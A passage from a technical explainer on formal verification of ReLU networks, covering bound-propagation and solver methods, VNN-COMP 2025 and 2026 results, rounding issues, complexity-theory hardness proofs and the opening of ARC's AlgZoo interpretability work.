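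Splitting the unstable ReLU, h2, into two cases also proves that y is at most 1. If h2 is off, then s ≤ 1 and y = s. If h2 is on, then s ≥ 1 and y = 2 − s. Splitting needs no approximation, but n unstable ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases.

### Bounds in deeper networks

König and colleagues explain that approximate bounds tend to get looser from one layer to the next because each layer's bounds depend on those of the layer before. The tent map is an extreme example. For inputs between 0 and 1, its true output is always between 0 and 1, however many copies are applied in sequence. Interval arithmetic puts the output between −2 and 2 for one copy, and between −2,046 and 1,024 for ten.

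The triangle relaxation gives much tighter bounds if a program applies it to one copy at a time. It bounds the first copy's output between 0 and 1, so the second copy's inputs have the same range as the first's, and the same calculation works for every later copy. The bounds are still 0 and 1 after ten copies, so the program has proved that the output stays in that range on all 1,024 pieces without checking each piece separately.

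### Reluplex and its successors

Early complete verifiers used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The best known of these verifiers, Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints.

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its total and one for its output, and at first ignores the link between them. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, it looks for an input where y does:

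1. The simplex algorithm finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, such as s = 2, a total of 1 for h2, h2 = 0 and y = 2.
2. The program checks the ReLUs. With a total of 1, h2 should be 1 and not 0.
3. It tries to repair the mismatch. Raising h2 to 1 makes y equal 0, while lowering the total to 0 makes s and y equal 1. Neither keeps y above 1.5, so the simplex algorithm has to look for new values.
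4. If repairs to the same ReLU keep failing, the program splits it into an on case and an off case. Here neither case allows y above 1.5, so there is no counterexample and the claim is true.

This saves time if the program can settle the question after splitting only a few of the ReLUs.

Katz and several of the same colleagues followed Reluplex with Marabou in 2019. NeuralSAT, a newer verifier from George Mason University, adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When the program finds that a combination of on and off states is impossible, it records that combination and skips other cases that contain it.

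### The mixed-integer encoding

Mixed-integer programming finds the highest or lowest value of a formula when some of its variables must be whole numbers. To use it for verification, a program gives each unstable ReLU an extra variable a, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. The constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

For h2, l is −1 and u is 1, so the last two constraints become h2 ≤ a and h2 ≤ z + 1 − a. When a is 0, the first forces h2 to be 0. When a is 1, the second forces h2 to equal its total, z.

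These are called big-M constraints because the constants u and −l must be big enough not to exclude any value that can occur. A solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle relaxation again, and then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately where necessary.

Constants that are too big are still correct, but they make the first step much less useful. If a program used 100 instead of 1 for h2, the relaxed lower bound on y would fall from 0 to −99. Programs therefore calculate tight bounds before building the constraints. Even so, König and colleagues note that both mixed-integer and SMT problems can take a lot of computing time.

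### Linear bound propagation

CROWN bounds a network's output without calling a solver. It puts one straight line above each unstable ReLU and another below it, then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the output lies between two weighted sums of the inputs.

The upper bound on y depends on the line below h2. Any line of the form k(s − 1) works if its slope k is between 0 and 1. Substituting it gives

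y = s − 2·h2 ≤ s − 2k(s − 1) = (1 − 2k)s + 2k.

With k = 0, the right-hand side is s, which can be as high as 2, so the proof fails. It also fails with k = 1, because the right-hand side is then 2 − s, which can also be 2. With k = 1/2, the right-hand side is 1 for every input, as low as the bound from the triangle relaxation. Any slope k from 1/4 to 3/4 would prove the claim.

A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts its initial slopes step by step to tighten the bounds. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly.

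### Branch and bound

Many complete verifiers combine fast bounds with splitting:

1. Search for a counterexample, for instance by changing an input step by step in the direction that moves the output towards a forbidden value.
2. If the search fails, calculate bounds on the output over the whole set of inputs.
3. If the bounds don't prove the property, split the problem into two smaller ones.
4. Repeat for each smaller problem until every one has a proof or one of them yields a counterexample.

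A program that splits a ReLU has to make use of the condition that defines each case. When h2 is off, y = s, but s can still be 2 on the full square. The proof also needs s ≤ 1. A method called β-CROWN includes such a condition by adding a quantity that can't be negative in that case. Here 1 − s can't be negative, so

y = s ≤ s + (1 − s) = 1.

In the on case, s − 1 can't be negative, so y = 2 − s ≤ 2 − s + (s − 1) = 1.

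Programs can also split the inputs. Suppose a program uses only interval arithmetic and cuts the unit square in half across x1. The upper bound on the left half is 1.5, which is low enough to prove the claim there, but on the right half it is still 2. If the program keeps halving whichever part fails, alternating between x2 and x1, it proves the claim with five boxes. Proving the tighter claim that y ≤ 1.01 this way would take more than 1,000 boxes, because near the line s = 1 interval arithmetic is accurate enough only on very small boxes. Splitting the ReLU instead proves either claim with two cases.

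Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for a network with 5 inputs, but about 10²³⁶ for one that takes a 784-pixel picture. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for smaller networks and ReLUs for larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once.

### ACAS Xu, from days to minutes

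The aircraft networks with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system follows the one with the lowest score. The Reluplex paper defines ten properties for these networks. Verifiers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems.

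In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, each program had 116 seconds per problem. Three programs solved all 186 problems, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but the competition doesn't show how much.

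*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results that give some idea of what each technique contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that uses CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate, an early prototype that combines interval arithmetic with input splitting, proved 85. The three best programs proved all 139.

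Verification programs don't have to list every region of the network, because one bound can cover thousands of regions, and a verifier can stop as soon as a rough bound is good enough.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the programs on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

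The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. On the regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances, NeuralSAT 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. All 124 instances that α,β-CROWN did not settle involved image classifiers.

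The 2026 results, presented in Lisbon in July, covered 13 programs on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN again solved the most regular instances, 3,164 of 3,373. The newcomer Vibecheck was second with 3,108, followed by PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. These results cannot be compared directly with those of 2025 because the benchmarks changed. The organisers would like future benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

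In both years, the best programs used linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. SuperSimple's results suggest why they need such complex methods. Across the regular benchmarks of 2026, it found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but produced only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. A proof has to cover the whole set of inputs, whereas one input is enough for a counterexample. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the methods.

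Programs that rely on samples can be badly wrong about a whole set of inputs. SobolBox tries many inputs, searches around the most promising ones and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. One 2025 benchmark had 1,080 instances from sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. SobolBox reported that 795 of the properties held, but α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080. At most 433 could therefore hold, so at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were wrong.

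### Which networks run out of time

The table shows how many instances two of the leading programs settled in selected 2025 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 185 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
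| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 | 148 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 86 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 103 of 200 |
| VGG16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has at least 36 times as many as the CIFAR-100 networks, but α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 instance and only 65% of the CIFAR-100 ones. Difficulty also depends on the set of inputs. Some VGG16 instances allow only one pixel to change, which presumably leaves most ReLUs unable to switch. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also exclude instances that CROWN could prove immediately, so a random picture would usually be easier to verify than these figures suggest.

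A network with few layers can still be hard to verify. Each network in the logic-puzzle benchmark has one hidden layer and encodes a formula of true-or-false variables. PyRAT found the counterexample in all 50 networks that had one but proved only 9 of the 50 true properties. Researchers use the same kind of encoding to prove that verification is hard in the worst case.

ReluSplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen at George Mason University, provides the most direct evidence of how unstable ReLUs affect verification. It rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs without changing the function, which makes the same property harder to verify. Of the 220 instances in the 2025 ReluSplitter benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 171, PyRAT 77, and a third program, nnenum, 24.

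A similar change to the exclusive-or network shows why this happens. On the unit square, h1 has the same value as

1 + ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(1 − s).

Replacing h1 with this expression leaves every output on the square unchanged, but the network now has three unstable ReLUs instead of one. Because the triangle relaxation treats each of them separately, at s = 1 it allows the new ReLU(s − 1) to be as high as 1/2 while h2 is 0, although the two are always equal. This raises the upper bound on y from 1 to 1.5. The new bound is still just tight enough to prove the original claim, but a program would now have to split to prove that y ≤ 1.2.

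Wider networks also tend to time out more often. One of the 2026 benchmarks draws on three pairs of image classifiers, each consisting of a standard network and a wider one. Its designer, Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each:

| Pictures and size of change | Standard network timed out | Wider network timed out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
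| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

The fraction is the largest change allowed in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Width made almost no difference in the second pair. Verification also timed out less often for that pair than for the first, even though the allowed changes were four times as large. This is probably because Kaulen had trained each network to withstand changes of the size used in its test, which can make a network easier to verify. The second pair also classified fewer pictures correctly, about 57% compared with about 84% for the first.

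Whether a check times out also depends on the program. König and colleagues tested several verification programs on 79 image classifiers, using about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time, and found that none was best on every problem. Programs that solved similar numbers of instances often solved different ones. One program's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network is hard to verify with every method.

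### What a proof leaves out

A proof that a property holds is a certificate, which is different from an explanation of how the network works. The CROWN bound with k = 1/2 gives a very short certificate for the exclusive-or network:

y = s − 2·h2 ≤ s − (s − 1) = 1.

Anyone who knows that h2 is at least half of s − 1 can check this line without noticing that the network computes exclusive-or, or that its output falls to 0 when both inputs are 1. Many other networks satisfy the same bound, including one that always outputs 0.

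A certificate proves only the stated property. Proving all 139 true properties of the aircraft networks doesn't rule out bad advice in encounters that the ten properties leave out. For image classifiers, a typical property is that small changes to one picture don't change the answer. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the first pair classified 83.54% of the test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and stable under changes of up to 2/255 for only 66.04%. It ran out of time on another 6.58%. The successful proofs don't cover a new photograph unless it is almost identical to one of the test pictures.

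Some useful properties were also awkward to state until recently. A regulator who asks whether a risk score can ever rise when a defendant's record improves must compare the network's outputs for two inputs. The competition's original file format could not express such comparisons directly, so benchmark designers had to build them into the network itself. The version released in 2026 allows several copies of a network in one property, and one new benchmark tests whether the aircraft networks respond in a consistent direction when an input changes.

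Someone could try to understand a network by running many queries on a verifier. If the verifier proved that y ≤ 1 and found a counterexample to y ≤ 0.99, they would know that the exclusive-or network's maximum on the square is between 0.99 and 1. Further queries could locate the inputs that reach this maximum. The answers would be reliable facts about the whole set, but the person would still have to find the pattern that connects them.

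People can rarely read the proof itself. If a program has to split 20 ReLUs in every combination, the proof has more than a million cases, each with its own list of bounds. Most programs in the competition don't have to write the proof down, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring one as a longer-term goal. A counterexample is much easier to check because it takes only one run of the network.

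Users have to trust the verifier, and verifiers make mistakes. One 2025 benchmark had a hidden counterexample in each of its 50 instances, so every property was false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but CORA reported that 18 of the properties held, and NeuralSAT reported that 12 did. The benchmark's designers say such answers probably indicate a bug.

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, reported in the same year that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties held. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong, possibly because one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV received no penalties and ranked first on that benchmark under the organisers' stricter test for counterexamples, but it received 19 penalties and scored 0 under a slightly more lenient test.

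Wehbe and Bak at Stony Brook University developed Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, which raises a newer question about whether its results can be trusted. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in 2026. This is encouraging, but comparing its answers with those of other programs can't reveal an error they all share.

### Rounding errors

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every step, so a proof that is correct for the network as mathematically defined can be wrong for the network as it runs on a computer.

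The untidy version of the exclusive-or network multiplies h1 by 0.4. A computer would often store this weight as the closest 32-bit number, which is about 0.400000006. At the input (1, 0), h1 is 2.5 and h2 is 0, so exact arithmetic with the stored weight gives an output of about 1.000000015, and the claim that y ≤ 1 is false. But a computer that uses 32-bit arithmetic rounds this output to exactly 1, so the input doesn't look like a counterexample.

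The 2025 organisers found that the same counterexample gave different outputs on different hardware, breaking the property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that allowed an error of 0.000001. The choice of tolerance didn't affect the first four places, but it reversed the order of the fifth and sixth.

In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted set of inputs, and they ran the network on each one in a fixed software environment. If the network's output broke the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample still earned full points, but the organisers didn't penalise programs that claimed the property held. Two programs could therefore score points for opposite answers. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and accept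 that borderline cases may still depend on how a computer runs the network.

Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Leaving a margin also helps. The exclusive-or network's true maximum output is 1, so a rounding error of one part in a million can't invalidate a proof that the output stays below 1.5.

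## What complexity theory proves about depth and input dimension

Verifiers still run out of time on some networks. Better verifiers may settle many of those cases, but computational complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no verifier can be fast on every network. The theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### Questions that ReLUs make hard

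In complexity theory, a problem is easy if some program solves every case in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the case's size, such as its square. Tracing one input through a ReLU network is easy in this sense because it uses each weight once. Predicting the effect of a particular change to the input is also easy, because a program can trace the altered input.

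NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check the evidence for a yes. Deciding whether a network ever gives a forbidden output is in NP, because the evidence is an input that produces one, and running the network once on that input confirms it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers think none exists. An NP-complete problem is both in NP and NP-hard.

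Questions about all inputs are easy to answer for a network without ReLUs, because its layers merge into one affine formula. Finding that formula's highest value over inputs that satisfy linear constraints is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that every verification problem researchers had previously studied is easy for such networks. With ReLUs, deciding whether an output can fall outside given limits is NP-complete, and verification is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

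This contrast assumes that the weights are fixed. Wurm also considers faults that alter the weights stored in a computer's memory, and proves that verification is then at least NP-hard even without ReLUs. The layers multiply one unknown weight by another, so the output is no longer linear in the unknowns.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to rewrite every case of a known NP-hard problem as a case of the new one. A common starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logic formula. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "A or B or not C".

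Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, encodes each clause with four ReLUs in a single hidden layer. The inputs a, b and c lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For the clause above, the neurons are:

- ReLU(a − 1/2), ReLU(b − 1/2) and ReLU(1/2 − c), each with an output weight of 2/3
- ReLU((a + b − c)/3), with an output weight of −1

Each true part of the clause adds 1/3 to the output, and the fourth neuron takes away 1/3 for every true part after the first:

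| True parts | First three neurons add | Fourth neuron subtracts | Clause output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The network adds up the outputs for all the clauses. If some choice of values satisfies all m clauses, the output reaches m/3.

Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the network's total output, so inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum. At a = b = c = 1/2, for example, the clause contributes −1/6. The highest output is therefore exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once, and a verifier that could always quickly determine whether the output reaches m/3 would solve 3-SAT quickly.

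The weights in this network are tidy enough that a reader could recover the formula from them, say what every neuron does and trace any input correctly. But a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false, and the reader might still not know whether any of them satisfies every clause. So even when a network's weights are tidy, it can be hard to know how the network behaves on all inputs.

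### Does it help to have few inputs?

That network needs an input for every variable, so the difficulty might disappear if the number of inputs were small. This kind of question belongs to parameterized complexity, the study of whether a problem stays feasible when one quantity is small and everything else can grow.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) explains fixed-parameter tractability with two NP-complete problems about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The first is to find k points that touch every line, which a program can do in about 2^k steps multiplied by the size of the graph. The second is to find k points that are all joined to one another, and every known method takes a number of steps that has k in the exponent of the graph's size. For k = 10, doubling the size of the graph doubles the work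 for the first problem, but it multiplies the number of groups to consider in the second by more than 1,000. Problems like the first are called fixed-parameter tractable.

Verification resembles the second problem, according to Froese, Grillo and colleagues' *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2026). They study positivity, the problem of deciding whether a network's output is ever above zero. They write n for the width and ℓ for the number of layers including the output layer, so there are ℓ − 1 hidden layers.

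The obvious method is to list every region and find the highest output in each by solving a linear program. The first hidden layer's borders cut the d-dimensional input space into at most about n^d regions. The second layer's borders are flat within each of these regions, so they cut each region into at most about n^d parts. After all the hidden layers, there are at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions.

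| Network | n^((ℓ−1)d) |
|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 1 hidden layer of 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 inputs, 1 hidden layer of 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 inputs, 1 hidden layer of 50 | 6.25 million |
| 2 inputs, 2 hidden layers of 50 | 6.25 million |
| 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 | about 9 × 10⁵⁰ |

Doubling the width of the first network multiplies the limit by four. Doubling either the inputs or the hidden layers squares it.

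### Why no method does much better

Froese and colleagues prove that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used but unproven conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The proof for one hidden layer starts from a problem that amounts to picking one person from each of k teams so that all k people know one another. If the hypothesis is true, the time this takes must grow roughly like the total number of people on the teams raised to a power proportional to k.

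The network has only one input per team. Each person has a number, and an input selects a person when it is close to that person's number. Three ReLUs create a narrow spike in the output around that number, rising from 0 to 1 and back to 0. For each pair of people from different teams who know each other, three more ReLUs create a spike where the sum of the two inputs matches the sum of their numbers. The numbers come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so each of these spikes matches only one pair.

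If a suitable group exists, the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2, with 1 for each of the k people and 1 for each pair. Otherwise, the output is at least 1 lower for every input. With ten teams of 100 people, the network has only ten inputs, but there are 10²⁰ possible groups with one person from each team.

Each neuron in this network uses at most two inputs and has small weights. Froese and colleagues point out that sparse, small weights therefore don't make the worst case easier to verify.

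The word "essentially" leaves room for some improvement. Nobody has ruled out a method with half the exponent, which would cut the table's 2,500 to 50 and its 9 × 10⁵⁰ to about 3 × 10²⁵.

### Depth, width and dimension separately

If the number of inputs and layers is fixed, verification takes time polynomial in the width. Width alone therefore does not make it hard in this sense, although the exponent may be far too large to be practical.

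Depth alone can make positivity hard to decide. A network with one input and one hidden layer has so few linear pieces that a program can check them all. But Froese and colleagues prove that deciding positivity is NP-hard for networks with one input when the number of layers is unlimited.

The construction encodes many choices as the digits of a single number. If there are ten options for each of three choices, the input 307 stands for options 3, 0 and 7. The first hidden layer contains approximate steps that switch from 0 to 1 at 100, 200 and so on up to 900. For 307, these steps add up to 3. Subtracting 300 leaves 7, and the next two layers recover the 0 and the 7 in the same way. The remaining layers test whether the chosen options satisfy a logic formula.

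Drawing a one-input network as a curve doesn't help much here. For ten choices with 100 options each, the input runs from 0 to 10²⁰, and the curve may rise above zero only in a few narrow places.

Depth and input dimension multiply each other in the exponent (ℓ − 1)d, which is 30 for the aircraft-sized network. Froese and colleagues show that, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method can replace this product with something proportional to the number of layers plus the number of inputs.

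They also relate the number of hidden layers to levels of the W-hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that researchers believe are increasingly hard. With the number of inputs as the parameter, positivity is at least as hard as the problems in the first level for one hidden layer, the second level for two, and so on. Each extra layer lets a network evaluate another round of "and" or "or" in a logic formula.

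These results do not prove that every extra layer makes the problem harder, because they are only lower bounds on difficulty, and networks with one hidden layer might already belong at a higher level. Researchers also have not proved that the levels are all different.

### Questions that a second hidden layer makes hard

Depth is more clearly a problem for questions that are easy to answer for networks with one hidden layer but hard for networks with two. One such question is whether the network's function is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases along any straight line through the input space.

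With one hidden layer, each neuron bends the function along a flat border, and the sign of its output weight determines whether the bend is upwards or downwards. A program can test whether the function is convex by grouping the neurons that share a border, adding up their bends and checking that no total is negative. In the exclusive-or network, h2 has an output weight of −2 and no other neuron shares its border, so the function isn't convex.

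With two hidden layers, the question is NP-hard. Deciding whether a network outputs zero for every input is also NP-hard with two hidden layers, though it is easy with one. Applying another ReLU to the output of a network with one hidden layer gives a network with two, which outputs zero everywhere unless the original output is positive for some input. A method for recognising the zero function would therefore also decide whether the original output is ever positive, which is already hard with one hidden layer.

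Another question is whether two different inputs ever produce the same outputs. For a network with one hidden layer and d input variables, a program can answer this in (d + 1)^d steps multiplied by a polynomial in the network's size, so the check remains feasible for large networks when d is small. Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, this is no longer true for two hidden layers.

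These results fit the earlier observation that a later neuron's border depends on which earlier neurons are on. In a network with one hidden layer, a program can examine the borders one at a time.

### Input-convex networks

Some restrictions on the weights make questions about a network easier to answer. In an input-convex network, the weights in every layer after the first hidden layer are zero or positive, which guarantees that the network's function is convex at any depth.

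Froese and colleagues prove that a program can quickly compute how sensitive an input-convex ReLU network is to changes in its inputs. One measure of sensitivity is the largest possible change in the output when the inputs change by a total of 1. This equals the largest coefficient, ignoring sign, in any region's formula. Computing it takes 2d linear programs for an input-convex network with d inputs, but is NP-hard for ordinary ReLU networks, even those with one hidden layer. If the measure were 3, raising any one input by 0.1 would never change the output by more than 0.3, even if the change crossed borders between regions.

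If every input can change by up to 1 at the same time, the method needs 2^d linear programs for d inputs. Five inputs require 32 programs, and a 784-pixel picture requires about 10²³⁶.

The lowest output of an input-convex network is also easy to find. A program can replace each ReLU, h = max(0, z), with the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, because later weights are never negative, so a larger h can't lower the output. The highest output can be hard to find. Soltanalian describes a network that adds up |xi − xj| for every line in a graph, using two ReLUs per line. It is input-convex because all its output weights are 1. When every input is between 0 and 1, its highest output is the largest number of lines that can run between two groups that divide the graph's points, and finding that number is NP-hard.

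For a graph with one edge, this network computes |x1 − x2|, which is exclusive-or when the inputs are 0 or 1. Input-convex networks can therefore compute more than weighted sums, though they can't produce a function that rises and then falls, like the tent map.

### Adding noise to the weights

Hard cases might depend on weights that line up exactly. If so, a little random noise would make them easy, as it does for some other problems. The simplex algorithm for linear programs is slow on some carefully constructed cases, but small random changes to a case usually make the algorithm fast, which explains its speed in practice.

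Soltanalian proves that exact verification of ReLU networks can remain hard even after small random changes to their weights and biases. In the proof, an adversary chooses a network with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is then added to every weight and bias. Unless randomised programs can solve all NP problems quickly, no verifier that is always correct can have a polynomial running time, averaged over the noise, for every network the adversary might choose.

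The proof separates the yes and no cases by more than the noise is likely to move the output. It is already NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which at most 90% of the clauses can be true together. With 600 clauses, the encoded network's highest output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second, so a verifier only has to check whether it exceeds 190. Noise would have to move the output by 10 to change the answer, but Soltanalian estimates that its average total effect is at most about 5. The probability that noise changes the answer is at most e⁻⁷⁵.

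The argument requires the large gap. In a numerical test that kept the gap fixed while the network grew to 128 times its original size, the most noise at which the argument still held fell from about 0.001 to less than 0.00001.

The work is a technical report by one researcher, who acknowledges relying substantially on language models to explore proofs and draft the text, so it deserves careful checking by others. An independent solver confirmed the formula for the highest output on 18 random examples, which tests the encoding but not the theorem about noise. That theorem covers only small noise, far below the level that removed most of the pieces from Hanin and Rolnick's tent-like network.

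### Questions about explanations

Barceló and colleagues count one type of model as more interpretable than another, for a particular question, if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first type. Their models take inputs made up of 0s and 1s and output yes or no.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
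| Do these particular inputs settle the answer? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Do any k inputs settle the answer? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the others give a yes? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with the yes and no answers swapped. Researchers believe that the Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder than anything in NP. For example, to show that some set of k inputs settles a network's answer, a program has to search for such a set and prove that changing the other inputs can't change the answer.

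The first question is a yes-or-no version of Rawshan and colleagues' task, which asked people to change a network's answer. For a linear model, a program can rank the inputs by how strongly each supports the current answer and flip the top k. This doesn't work for a ReLU network, because the effect of one input can depend on the others.

No task in this table is easier for ReLU networks than for linear models or trees. Finding a small set of inputs that settles the answer is easier for linear models than for trees, but counting is easier for trees. A program can quickly approximate the count for a linear model, which is impossible for ReLU networks under standard assumptions.

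The table doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, since the questions are already hard with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use a hierarchy similar to the W-hierarchy, with k as the parameter. They prove that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, counting the output layer. The proof assumes that the levels of the hierarchy are all different, and the result applies only to networks whose weights have few digits. The theorem supports the general belief that deeper networks are harder to interpret, but its next comparison is between 9 layers and 45, so it doesn't show that 12 layers are harder to interpret than 6.

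The third question also has a global version, which is to find a set of inputs that determines every answer. This is easy for a decision tree. Bassan and colleagues show that there is only one minimal set, consisting of every input that can change an answer, whereas a single answer can have exponentially many minimal sets.

For linear models, the global version is coNP-complete. An input with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other inputs brings the total close enough to the threshold, and finding such a combination can be hard. So some questions about linear models are hard to answer, even though these models have no ReLUs.

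Even where the global question is easy, a reader may learn very little from the answer. For an image classifier, the set of inputs that ever affect the output could include almost every pixel.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study a more ambitious kind of explanation called circuit discovery, which is the search for a part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour.

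### Do worst cases matter for trained networks and for people?

One objection to all these results is that trained networks may be nothing like the worst cases. The aircraft networks support this objection, because the best verifiers settled each competition problem on them within two minutes, even though listing their regions could take around 10⁵¹ steps by the general limit. Soltanalian says that his theorem doesn't predict how long a verifier will take on a typical trained network.

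Froese and colleagues accept that a network's structure could make it easy to verify, but they find it unclear which structural assumptions would be natural or whether trained networks satisfy them. Until someone finds such an assumption, a verifier that is fast on one set of networks may be slow on the next.

The results limit what any general method of explanation could achieve. Suppose every safe network had a short explanation that let a reader confirm its safety in polynomial time. A computer could follow the same steps, so proofs of safety would be as easy to check as counterexamples. Most researchers in complexity theory believe this is impossible for NP-hard problems of this kind. If they are right, some safe networks have no such explanation, however skilled the reader, though every network that people train might still have one.

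A second objection is that computational difficulty isn't the same as difficulty for people. Barceló and colleagues agree that their measure doesn't definitively capture interpretability, since most definitions depend on human judgement. A linear model with a million inputs is easy to trace by their measure, but people in the apartment-price experiment struggled with eight inputs.

Complexity theory therefore can't explain why people did so badly in the worksheet experiment, since both of its tasks are easy for a computer.

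## Attempts to understand small trained networks completely

Complexity theory doesn't rule out short explanations for the networks that people train. One way to look for them is to try to explain everything that a very small trained network does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, has tried this several times. In an early attempt, *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu looked for an argument from which to predict how accurately a small model picks the largest of several whole numbers.

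In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks trained on simple tasks, and invited other researchers to explain them. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. ARC also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but didn't manage to explain it fully.

### A network that takes in one number at a time

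ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.4, 1.5, 0.9, 0.2, the correct answer is position 3. These are recurrent networks, which take in one number at a time and use the same weights at every step:

- h₀ = 0
- hₜ = ReLU(W·hₜ₋₁ + u·xₜ), at each step t
- scores = V·hₖ, after the last step k

Here xₜ is the number that arrives at step t, and hₜ lists the outputs of all the hidden neurons after that step. The matrix W contains the weights between hidden neurons, u contains one weight from the input to each neuron, and V turns the final outputs into a score for each position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer.

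There are no biases, so a network with m hidden neurons and a list of k numbers has m² + m + km parameters. ARC describes three of these networks in detail:

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | ReLUs over all steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | about 99.99% |
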